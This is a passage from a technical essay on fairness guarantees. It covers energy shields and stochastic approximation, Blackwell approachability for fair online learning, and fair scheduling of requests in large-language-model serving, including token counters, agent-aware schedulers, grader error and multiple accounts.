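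This is stochastic approximation, a method of finding where a function is zero from noisy measurements by taking ever smaller steps. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the share can move as far as it needs to reach the fixpoint. Their squares have a finite sum, so the effect of random errors on the share fades over time. Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the fixpoint with probability 1, at a rate close to 1/√t.

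To make the share converge to a chosen value μ*, the designer sets the energy there to

ζ(μ*) = (μ* − p)/(1 − p) if p < μ*, and ζ(μ*) = (p − μ*)/p otherwise.

With p = 0.65 and μ* = 0.5, this is 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23, as in the table. The pivot must also lie on the far side of the target from p, because with a pivot at the target itself, the share would settle somewhere between 0.5 and 0.65.

In the long run, the shield switches 23% of the picks of company 1. These picks make up 65% of all picks, so the shield overrides 15% of all decisions. No shield can bring the share to 0.5 with fewer overrides, because changing one decision in a hundred moves the share by only one percentage point. If any share from 0.49 to 0.51 is acceptable, aiming for 0.51 reduces the overrides to 14%.

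Like the coin-tossing scheduler, an energy shield can therefore guarantee balance with probability 1, but not bounded difference. By a standard approximation, the difference between the two counts after t adverts has a standard deviation of about 0.4√t under the shield in the table. After 10,000 adverts, the standard deviation is about 40, compared with 100 for the coin.

### How long before the share is reliable?

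For a running target from L to U, Cano and colleagues bound the probability that the share is outside it after t decisions by

exp(−t · (L − μ*)²/32) + exp(−t · (U − μ*)²/32).

For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with μ* = 0.5, this is 2 · exp(−t/3,200), which falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The theorem as stated requires p to be inside the interval, and 0.65 is outside it, but the proof only needs the fixpoint to be inside.

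The proof has a gap, because it applies an inequality for martingales to a sum whose weights depend on later decisions. The bound is still true, since a simpler argument, which is not in the paper, gives a much stronger one. Whenever the share is above 0.5, company 1 gets the next advert with probability at most one half. So since the last time the share was at or below 0.5, company 1 has done no better than heads in a series of fair coin tosses, apart from the first advert. By Hoeffding's inequality for coin tosses, the probability that the share exceeds 0.6 after t adverts is at most

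exp(−2 · (0.1t − 0.5)²/t).

The same bound applies to shares below 0.4. Together they give a probability below 5% after 195 adverts instead of 11,800.

### Finding the least intrusive shield

Cano and colleagues also give an algorithm for designing the shield. It starts with a family of energy functions ordered by steepness, all of which lead to a share within the limit target. It then uses binary search to search for the least steep function that keeps the risk of leaving the running target below a chosen level.

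To estimate this risk for one energy function, the algorithm computes it exactly up to some step T and uses the bound for everything after that. Let V(t, c) be the probability of a violation from step t to step T if company 1 has received c of the first t adverts. V(t, c) is 1 if c/t is outside the running target. At step T it is otherwise 0, and at earlier steps it is

V(t, c) = f(c/t) · V(t + 1, c + 1) + (1 − f(c/t)) · V(t + 1, c).

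The number of combinations of t and c grows with the square of T. The paper's experiments used values of T up to 15,000, which gives about 112 million combinations. T was this large because the bound is loose. For the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, the loose bound puts the risk of any later violation below 5% only from about decision 37,600, while the coin-tossing bound does so from about decision 390.

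A steeper function with the same pivot can lead to more violations, because it also moves the fixpoint toward the pivot. If the pivot is at 0.41, a shield that settles at 0.42 can fall below 0.4 more often than a milder one that settles at 0.5. The binary search relies on a theorem that rules this out, so it may miss the least intrusive shield. The shield it returns still meets the limit on risk, because the algorithm checks each candidate directly.

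### Equal acceptance rates for two groups

With groups A and B, the shield tracks A's acceptance rate minus B's instead of a share. When this difference is above the pivot, the shield sometimes rejects a member of A whom the classifier would accept, or accepts a member of B whom it would reject. Below the pivot, it does the opposite.

Suppose the classifier accepts 70% of group A and 40% of group B. For the difference to converge to zero, the energy at zero must be 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. The shield then rejects about 23% of the people from A whom the classifier would accept, and accepts 23% of those from B whom it would reject. Both acceptance rates settle at about 54%.

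This version of the shield does not always make the fewest possible overrides. If 80% of people come from group A, it overrides about 16% of all decisions. Raising group B's acceptance rate to 70% would close the gap by overriding only 6% of all decisions, because group B is small. The shield instead changes decisions in both groups, using the same probability for each regardless of size.

The constants in the short-term bound for two groups are unreliable. The bound includes a chance η that one group has appeared too rarely. If the smaller group makes up 20% of people, the proof supports only a chance about 20 times as large as the stated η.

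### Energy shields against earlier shields

In one simulation, the algorithm picked company 1 with probability 0.3, the running target was 0.4 to 0.6 and the limit target was 0.49 to 0.51. Cano and colleagues compared an energy shield with a periodic shield and a simple deterministic one that intervenes only when the next decision would push company 1's share outside the interval. With the two older shields set to the running target, the share stayed near the edge of the interval. Set to the limit target, both intervened more than the energy shield.

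This advantage must come mainly from the early decisions, because in the long run a shield that holds the share at 0.49 overrides 19% of decisions and one that brings it to 0.5 overrides 20%. The deterministic shield also meets the limit target if the designer gives it that interval. The main benefit of an energy shield is that it can tolerate a wide interval at first and still gradually approach a narrow one.

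The researchers also ran the two-group version on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit with three kinds of classifier. They compared it with the Static-Fair and Dynamic shields that Cano and colleagues had introduced earlier. The energy shield had a running target of 0.15 for the gap in acceptance rates and a limit target of 0.075. Each run had 500 decisions, and these are the averages over 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and classifier:

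| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Gap at the end | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest final gap in 15 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were the three on German Credit with gender as the protected attribute, where it averaged about one intervention or fewer per run. With the ordinary classifier, its final gap there was 0.095, above the limit target.

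The comparison favours the energy shield somewhat, because the older shields only had to keep the gap within 0.15. The Dynamic shield stayed within that limit in every combination, with about a quarter of the interventions. The results also don't include accuracy, and lost accuracy was the main drawback of the earlier shields.

### When the rate is unknown or changes

The convergence theorem assumes that p is known, that it never changes, and that decisions are independent. The first assumption is easy to drop, because the shield can estimate p from the algorithm's original picks and update the energy function as the estimate improves. Cano and colleagues prove that the share still converges to the target, and in simulations it converged only slightly more slowly.

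A change in the rate is a bigger problem. Suppose the website retrains its algorithm and it now picks company 1 exactly half the time, which is fair without a shield. If nobody adjusts the shield in the first table, it keeps switching some picks of company 1, and the outcome becomes unfair because company 1's share settles at about 0.46.

If the rate keeps changing unpredictably, no shield of this kind can promise an exact limit, but a steep energy function can still keep the share within an interval. Suppose the algorithm never picks company 1. Below the pivot, the shield still gives it a proportion ζ(μ) of the adverts, so the share rises whenever ζ(μ) is larger than μ. In the same way, even if the algorithm always picks company 1, the share falls above the pivot whenever 1 − ζ(μ) is smaller than μ. In the long run the share therefore stays between the points L and R on either side of the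 pivot where

ζ(L) = L and ζ(R) = 1 − R.

With the pivot at 0.5, the mild function 4 · (μ − 0.5)² guarantees only a share between 0.25 and 0.75. The steeper function 1 − exp(−128 · (μ − 0.5)²) narrows this to between about 0.43 and 0.57.

This argument doesn't require independent decisions. It holds even if the algorithm uses the record to favour one company, as long as it can't predict the shield's random choices. But the short-term bounds can fail if the algorithm's picks come in streaks.

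The shield must also be free to change decisions. To bring a rate of 0.65 down to 0.5, it has to switch 23% of the picks of company 1. If a contract or a technical limit protects more than 77% of those picks from change, the shield cannot reach the target. On a game graph the restriction can be worse, because a node may have no edge that serves the user who is behind.

### Steering against an opponent

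Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied a more general steering problem in which the environment is an opponent that can adapt. In each round, the agent and the environment choose at the same time, possibly at random, and their choices determine a vector (a list of numbers). For fairness, each number could record whether a particular user got service. A set of vectors is approachable if the agent can make the average vector converge to the set, whatever the environment does.

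Suppose the environment announces the probabilities with which it will choose in the next round. A closed convex set is approachable if the agent always has a reply that puts the expected vector in the set. If some probabilities leave the agent without such a reply, the environment can use them in every round and keep the average a fixed distance from the set, so it doesn't need memory to win, just as on finite game graphs.

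Surprisingly, this condition is enough even though the agent doesn't see the environment's choice in advance. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give an example in which the agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, the environment picks y, and the target is the set of vectors with x = y. The agent can't guarantee a match in a single round without knowing y. But if it copies the environment's previous number each round, the averages of x and y differ by at most 1/T after T rounds.

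Blackwell's general rule uses the current average m and the nearest point c in the target set. The agent chooses its probabilities so that, whatever the environment does, the expected next vector r satisfies

(m − c) · (r − c) ≤ 0.

Geometrically, r must lie on the far side of the plane through c at right angles to the line from m to c. The next vector is then not expected to push the average further from the set, apart from a small sideways effect. By Pythagoras' theorem, as in the earlier method for balance among three or more users, the distance to the set after n rounds shrinks like 1/√n. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) bounds the expected distance by 2√(K/n), where K is the largest squared length of a vector. If no vector is longer than 1, the expected distance is at most 0.1 after 400 rounds.

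Blackwell's rule produces familiar strategies in simple cases. In the lock example, let the vector be a single number, the change in job 1's lead during a turn, and let the target be zero. If job 1 is ahead on average, the rule gives the lock to job 2, because that is the only choice that can't increase the lead. If the agent can serve any of k users and the target is a share of 1/k for each, the rule always serves the user who has been served least.

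Approachability can steer the shares of many users at once, whereas energy shields steer a single number. However, the standard theorem assumes that the same choices are available in every round, so it doesn't apply directly to a game graph. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, prove that checking the condition is NP-hard in general, even when the target is a single point.

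### Which fairness goals are attainable?

In *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) use the theorem to find out which fairness goals an agent can meet at the same time. In each round a person arrives, drawn at random from a fixed population. The agent sees the person's features but learns their group only after making its decision. The environment chooses the outcome, such as whether the person repays a loan, and can react to everything that has happened so far. The agent doesn't know the population in advance but can estimate it as people arrive.

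Calibration means that if the agent forecasts a 30% chance of repayment for many people, about 30% of them repay. Demographic parity here means that the average forecast is the same for two groups. Chzhen and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve both, up to a small rounding error. If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could satisfy Blackwell's condition by giving everyone the same forecast, the overall repayment rate. The two goals are therefore weak, since a forecast that ignores everything about a person can meet both.

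The goals conflict if forecasts must be calibrated within each group. How much they conflict depends on the total variation distance D between the two groups' features. D is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both groups, and 1 if they always reveal a person's group. If the environment sees only the features when it chooses outcomes, the agent can achieve any combination in which

calibration error + parity gap = D,

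again up to rounding, where the calibration error adds up the errors of both groups. With D = 0.3, the agent can have perfect calibration and a parity gap of 0.3, perfect parity and a calibration error of 0.3, or 0.15 of each.

If the environment also observes the group, the right-hand side becomes 1, and the parity gap still can't usefully exceed D. With D = 0.3, the calibration error is at least 0.7, even if the agent gives up on parity. For example, the environment could make everyone in one group repay and nobody in the other. An agent that can't tell the groups apart and forecasts 50% for everyone is wrong by 0.5 in each group, for a total error of 1.

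Telling the agent each person's group before it decides removes this obstacle to calibration, so an agent that is not allowed to see the group may be unable to treat groups equally well by this measure. Chzhen and colleagues worked out these trade-offs only for two groups. Their general strategy also takes more computation as the number of groups grows, and it needs feedback after every decision, including rejections.

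## What should count as serving a user?

In the lock example, the scheduler that alternates between the jobs gives them equal numbers of turns but unequal numbers of calls. Whether it treats them equally depends on what we count, which we can't determine by proof. This choice comes up constantly in services that run large language models, because many people share the same processors and their requests differ greatly in size.

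A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The server processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, then generates the answer one token at a time. It processes requests from different clients in batches and keeps intermediate results for every token in memory, so memory limits the batch size. Nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes it.

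When a server handles requests in order of arrival, one client can delay everyone else by sending a flood of requests. Many providers therefore limit each client's requests per minute, but this wastes capacity when few clients are active.

### Counting tokens

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, proposed the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which keeps one counter per client:

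1. Each input token adds 1 to the client's counter and each output token adds 2, because output takes more work.
2. When the batch has room, the waiting client with the lowest counter goes first.
3. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, VTC raises its counter to the lowest counter among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.

If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the weighted tokens they receive in that period differ by at most

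2 · max(w_in · L, w_out · M),

where w_in and w_out are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the length of the longest prompt, and M is the number of tokens that fit in memory. In the paper's main tests M was 10,000, so the bound is 40,000 weighted tokens, however long the period lasts. That is about 62 requests of the average size in the paper's real traffic.

The bound holds because the counters of waiting clients never differ by more than U, the maximum in the formula. When VTC starts a request, it charges the prompt to the client with the lowest counter, raising that counter to at most w_in · L above the old minimum. Generating the answer can raise the counter further, but the client had the lowest counter when its latest request started, and its running requests can add at most w_out · M if all their tokens fit in memory together. The lowest counter never falls, because rule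 3 stops newcomers from joining below it.

While a client keeps waiting, rule 3 never applies to it, so its counter rises by exactly the service it receives. Its counter can be at most U behind another waiting client's at the start of a period and at most U ahead at the end, so it can receive at most 2U more service than the other client during that period.

The proof assumes that all the tokens of a client's running requests fit in memory together. This holds if the server reserves space for each full answer in advance, but not if it reuses the space of answers that finish early. Suppose the memory holds 100 tokens and one client's four simultaneous answers end after 25, 33, 50 and 100 tokens. Another client's 60-token prompt doesn't fit until the last answer ends. By then the first client has received 208 output tokens, more than the 200 that the bound allows.

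Sheng and colleagues also show that a scheduler that never interrupts a request and never leaves usable memory idle cannot guarantee a gap below w_out · M, because one client can fill the whole memory just before another arrives. More memory therefore allows larger gaps, and in their tests the gaps varied more with more memory.

They also replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to many different models. The gap in this table adds up how far each client falls behind the best-served one, leaving out service it never requested:

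| Scheduler | Largest gap | Average gap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 760 | 434 | 777 |
| VTC without rule 3 | 750 | 324 | 778 |
| VTC | 368 | 252 | 779 |
| At most 20 requests per minute each | 447 | 196 | 694 |
| At most 5 requests per minute each | 144 | 84 | 340 |

VTC halved the largest gap compared with serving requests in order of arrival, without reducing throughput. The strictest limit produced smaller gaps, but only by rejecting so many requests that the server did less than half as much work.

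### Users who are not waiting

The bound leaves out clients with nothing waiting because the server has no requests from them to process. The server could let them save up their unused share, but then a client who returned after an hour could shut everyone else out until it had used what it saved. Sheng and colleagues observed a milder form of this without rule 3. A client that had used less than its share for five minutes got more than half of the service in the next phase, when both clients were overloading the server.

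Rule 3 doesn't erase past differences. If Ana uses a million weighted tokens while Ben is asleep, they get nearly equal service once both are waiting, but Ana stays about a million tokens ahead. VTC therefore doesn't guarantee that the differences between all users' totals stay bounded. Here, "all users equally" means that users get nearly equal service while they are competing for it.

Clients who wait only some of the time have weaker guarantees. A client who waits throughout a period gets at most 4U less than any other client, including those who wait only some of the time. If a client has nothing waiting or running, the server will start its next request within 2(n − 1)U/a seconds, where n is the number of clients and a is the server's minimum speed in weighted tokens per second. With 27 clients, U = 20,000 and a = 1,000, that limit is over 17 minutes.

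A system can treat all users equally and still serve them poorly. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) shows that if the expected workload exceeds the available memory, no scheduler can stop delays from growing without limit.

### What newer schedulers count

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document that a client asks several questions about. The server can save its results for that text and reuse them, which reduces the computation later requests need. VTC doesn't account for this reuse and may switch between clients so often that the saved results are lost. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheduler that counts input toward a client's usage only if the server has to process it anew. The scheduler gives priority to requests whose beginnings are already in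 memory, but it skips clients who have used up their allowance. When every waiting client has used theirs up, each gets a further Q weighted tokens.

The bound on the service gap becomes 2(w_in · L + w_out · M + Q), which is looser than VTC's. With M = 10,000, L = 1,000 and Q = 5,000, it rises from 40,000 to 52,000. If eight servers share the work, the bound is eight times as large, or 416,000. In return, throughput was up to 2.87 times VTC's, and clients who sent ordinary amounts of work had delays about a third as long on average as under VTC.

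The two bounds also measure different things. A client whose documents are in memory can receive far more text than another client for the same charge.

Agents that work in several steps make many requests, and their users mostly care when the whole task finishes. *Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out the order in which agents would finish if they shared the server equally, then serves them in that order, giving each as much of the server as it can use. In a test with two agents, this cut the average completion time from 210 seconds to 166 without delaying either agent.

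The proof sets a limit on how much later an agent can finish than it would under ideal equal sharing, but not on the gap in service along the way. It assumes that the scheduler knows how much work each agent needs, but the scheduler's predictions are off by 53% on average. In tests, 92% of agents finished no later than under VTC, and the worst delay was 26%.

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much sharing slows each agent down. Its scheduler, Duru, estimates how long an agent's completed work would have taken if the agent had had the server to itself, then compares this with the service the agent would have received under equal sharing. A score of 1 means the agent got its fair share, and 2 means it got half of it.

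Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru reduced the 99th percentile of this score by an average of 44%, but fairness got worse in one combination. Throughput stayed between 92% and 127% of the baseline. These are measurements, with no proved bound on how far an agent can fall behind.

Lee and colleagues also show why a designer should look beyond the typical user. Keeping an agent's results in memory while it uses a tool, such as a database, improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0 (lower is better). But it worsened the 99th percentile from 6.6 to 10.7, because other agents had to wait for the memory.

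Some schedulers predict the length of each answer so they can count it toward the user's total in advance. This can reduce the typical gap in service between users, but it doesn't improve VTC's worst-case bound. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) points out that the same request can produce answers of different lengths, because the model samples tokens at random.

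Bad predictions can make service less equal than no predictions. In *Equinox*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a poor predictor raised VTC's largest service gap from 1,505 to 3,344, while a better one lowered it to 1,390. Their own scheduler, which also considers waiting time and how well the processors are used, lowered it to 866. *Equinox* too offers measurements but no theorem. Users may also try to manipulate the predictions, and *Jumping the Line* (2026) studies how adding text to a prompt can change its place in the queue.

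### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Suppose Ana and Ben share a server that delivers 420,000 weighted tokens an hour. Each sends a new request as soon as the last one is answered. Ana's requests cost 300 weighted tokens and 90% of the answers are useful. Ben's cost 1,200, and 60% of the answers are useful. The table gives the results after an hour, with Ana's figure first:

| What the scheduler equalises | Requests answered | Weighted tokens | Time per answer | Useful answers |
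|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 280 / 280 | 84,000 / 336,000 | 13 s / 13 s | 252 / 168 |
| Weighted tokens | 700 / 175 | 210,000 / 210,000 | 5 s / 21 s | 630 / 105 |
| Useful answers | 200 / 300 | 60,000 / 360,000 | 18 s / 12 s | 180 / 180 |

Each scheduler could come with a correct proof that it serves users equally. Equal tokens are a reasonable idea of fairness, because both users wait twice as long as they would with the server to themselves, but Ana gets six times as many useful answers as Ben. Equalising useful answers gives Ana only a sixth as many tokens as Ben, because the model is weaker at his tasks.

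Requests with the same number of tokens can use different amounts of resources. Yang and colleagues measure the memory a request occupies over time, which is about pd + d²/2 for a prompt of p tokens and an answer of d tokens. For a 500-token request, this comes to 120,000 if the prompt has 100 tokens and the answer 400, but only 45,000 if the prompt has 400 and the answer 100. VTC would count these requests as 900 and 600.

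The processing time a request takes also depends on what else is in the batch. Yao and Zhou (2026), in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling*, point out that the longest request largely determines how long each step takes, so it slows down shorter requests in the same batch. They limit how much the current lengths of requests in a batch can differ. Their algorithm achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput possible under that limit.

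The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. If one language needs twice as many tokens as another, its speakers get half as much text from an equal share of tokens.

### Quality has to be estimated

Two users can get the same number of tokens at the same speed but receive answers of different quality. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) developed a way to test whether chatbots treat users differently because of their demographic group. They examined six models across millions of interactions and 66 kinds of task, such as writing a résumé, and compared answers for two genders and four races. A language model graded the differences for harmful stereotypes, and independent human ratings supported its judgements. This kind of test compares group averages, so it can't show that any two individual users get equally good answers.

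VTC's proof works because the server can count exactly how many tokens it has processed. A scheduler that equalises good answers has to rely on a grader's estimates, because the server can't count good answers exactly.

Part of the error comes from chance. Suppose we grade 1,000 independent answers for each of two users and compare the proportions of good ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can be 95% confident only that the measured difference is within 6.1 percentage points of the true one. Reducing this margin to one point takes about 37,000 answers per user.

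More data doesn't remove a grader's systematic errors. Suppose the grader recognises all of Ana's good answers but misses one in ten of Ben's. If the scheduler keeps their recorded counts equal, then when each has 900 recorded good answers, Ana has actually had 900 and Ben 1,000. The true gap keeps growing at this rate, and Ana's share of the good answers settles at about 47% and Ben's at about 53%. The scheduler therefore provides neither bounded difference nor balance in good answers, even though its records satisfy both.

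We can then claim only that, with some stated probability, the true rates differ by no more than the measured difference plus margins for chance and for the grader's errors. People can estimate the grader's errors by checking a sample of its judgements, but that estimate has its own margin of error and may become outdated when the model or its users change.

Duru has a similar problem with time, since it has to estimate how long an agent's work would have taken without sharing. Its average error in tests was at most 1.9%, but an error of that size always in the same direction would reach 11 minutes over ten hours of work.

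Users usually can't check even the exact counts. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) notes that clients of hosted services can't observe how the provider groups, stores or schedules requests.

### One person, several accounts

A server counts service per account, and one person may have several accounts. Suppose ten people each have one account and always have requests waiting. VTC gives each about 10% of the service. If one of them opens four more accounts, that person gets five of the 14 shares, or 36%, and each of the others drops to 7%. The proof is still correct because the bound holds between every two accounts, but it doesn't guarantee equal service between people.

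Someone whose counter is ahead of the others can also benefit from opening a new account. The new account starts level with the lowest waiting counter, so switching to it can save up to U weighted tokens of waiting. Someone with a steady supply of new accounts can do this repeatedly.

One remedy is to have all of a person's accounts share one counter. Duru does something similar for agents that create sub-agents, which have to split the original agent's share between them. This works because the server can identify which agent created them. To do the same for people, the provider has to find out who owns each account. It could check identity documents, but that takes away some of users' privacy and may exclude those without documents.

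The provider could instead give each account a share in proportion to what it pays. VTC supports this by dividing the amount each token adds to an account's service counter by the account's weight. A user then gains nothing by splitting a payment across five accounts, but people who pay more get more service.

The opposite problem arises when many people share an account. If a company's 200 employees use one account, VTC gives them the same total share as one person. The provider could give that account a weight of 200, but it would have to verify the number of employees, since the company gains by overstating it.
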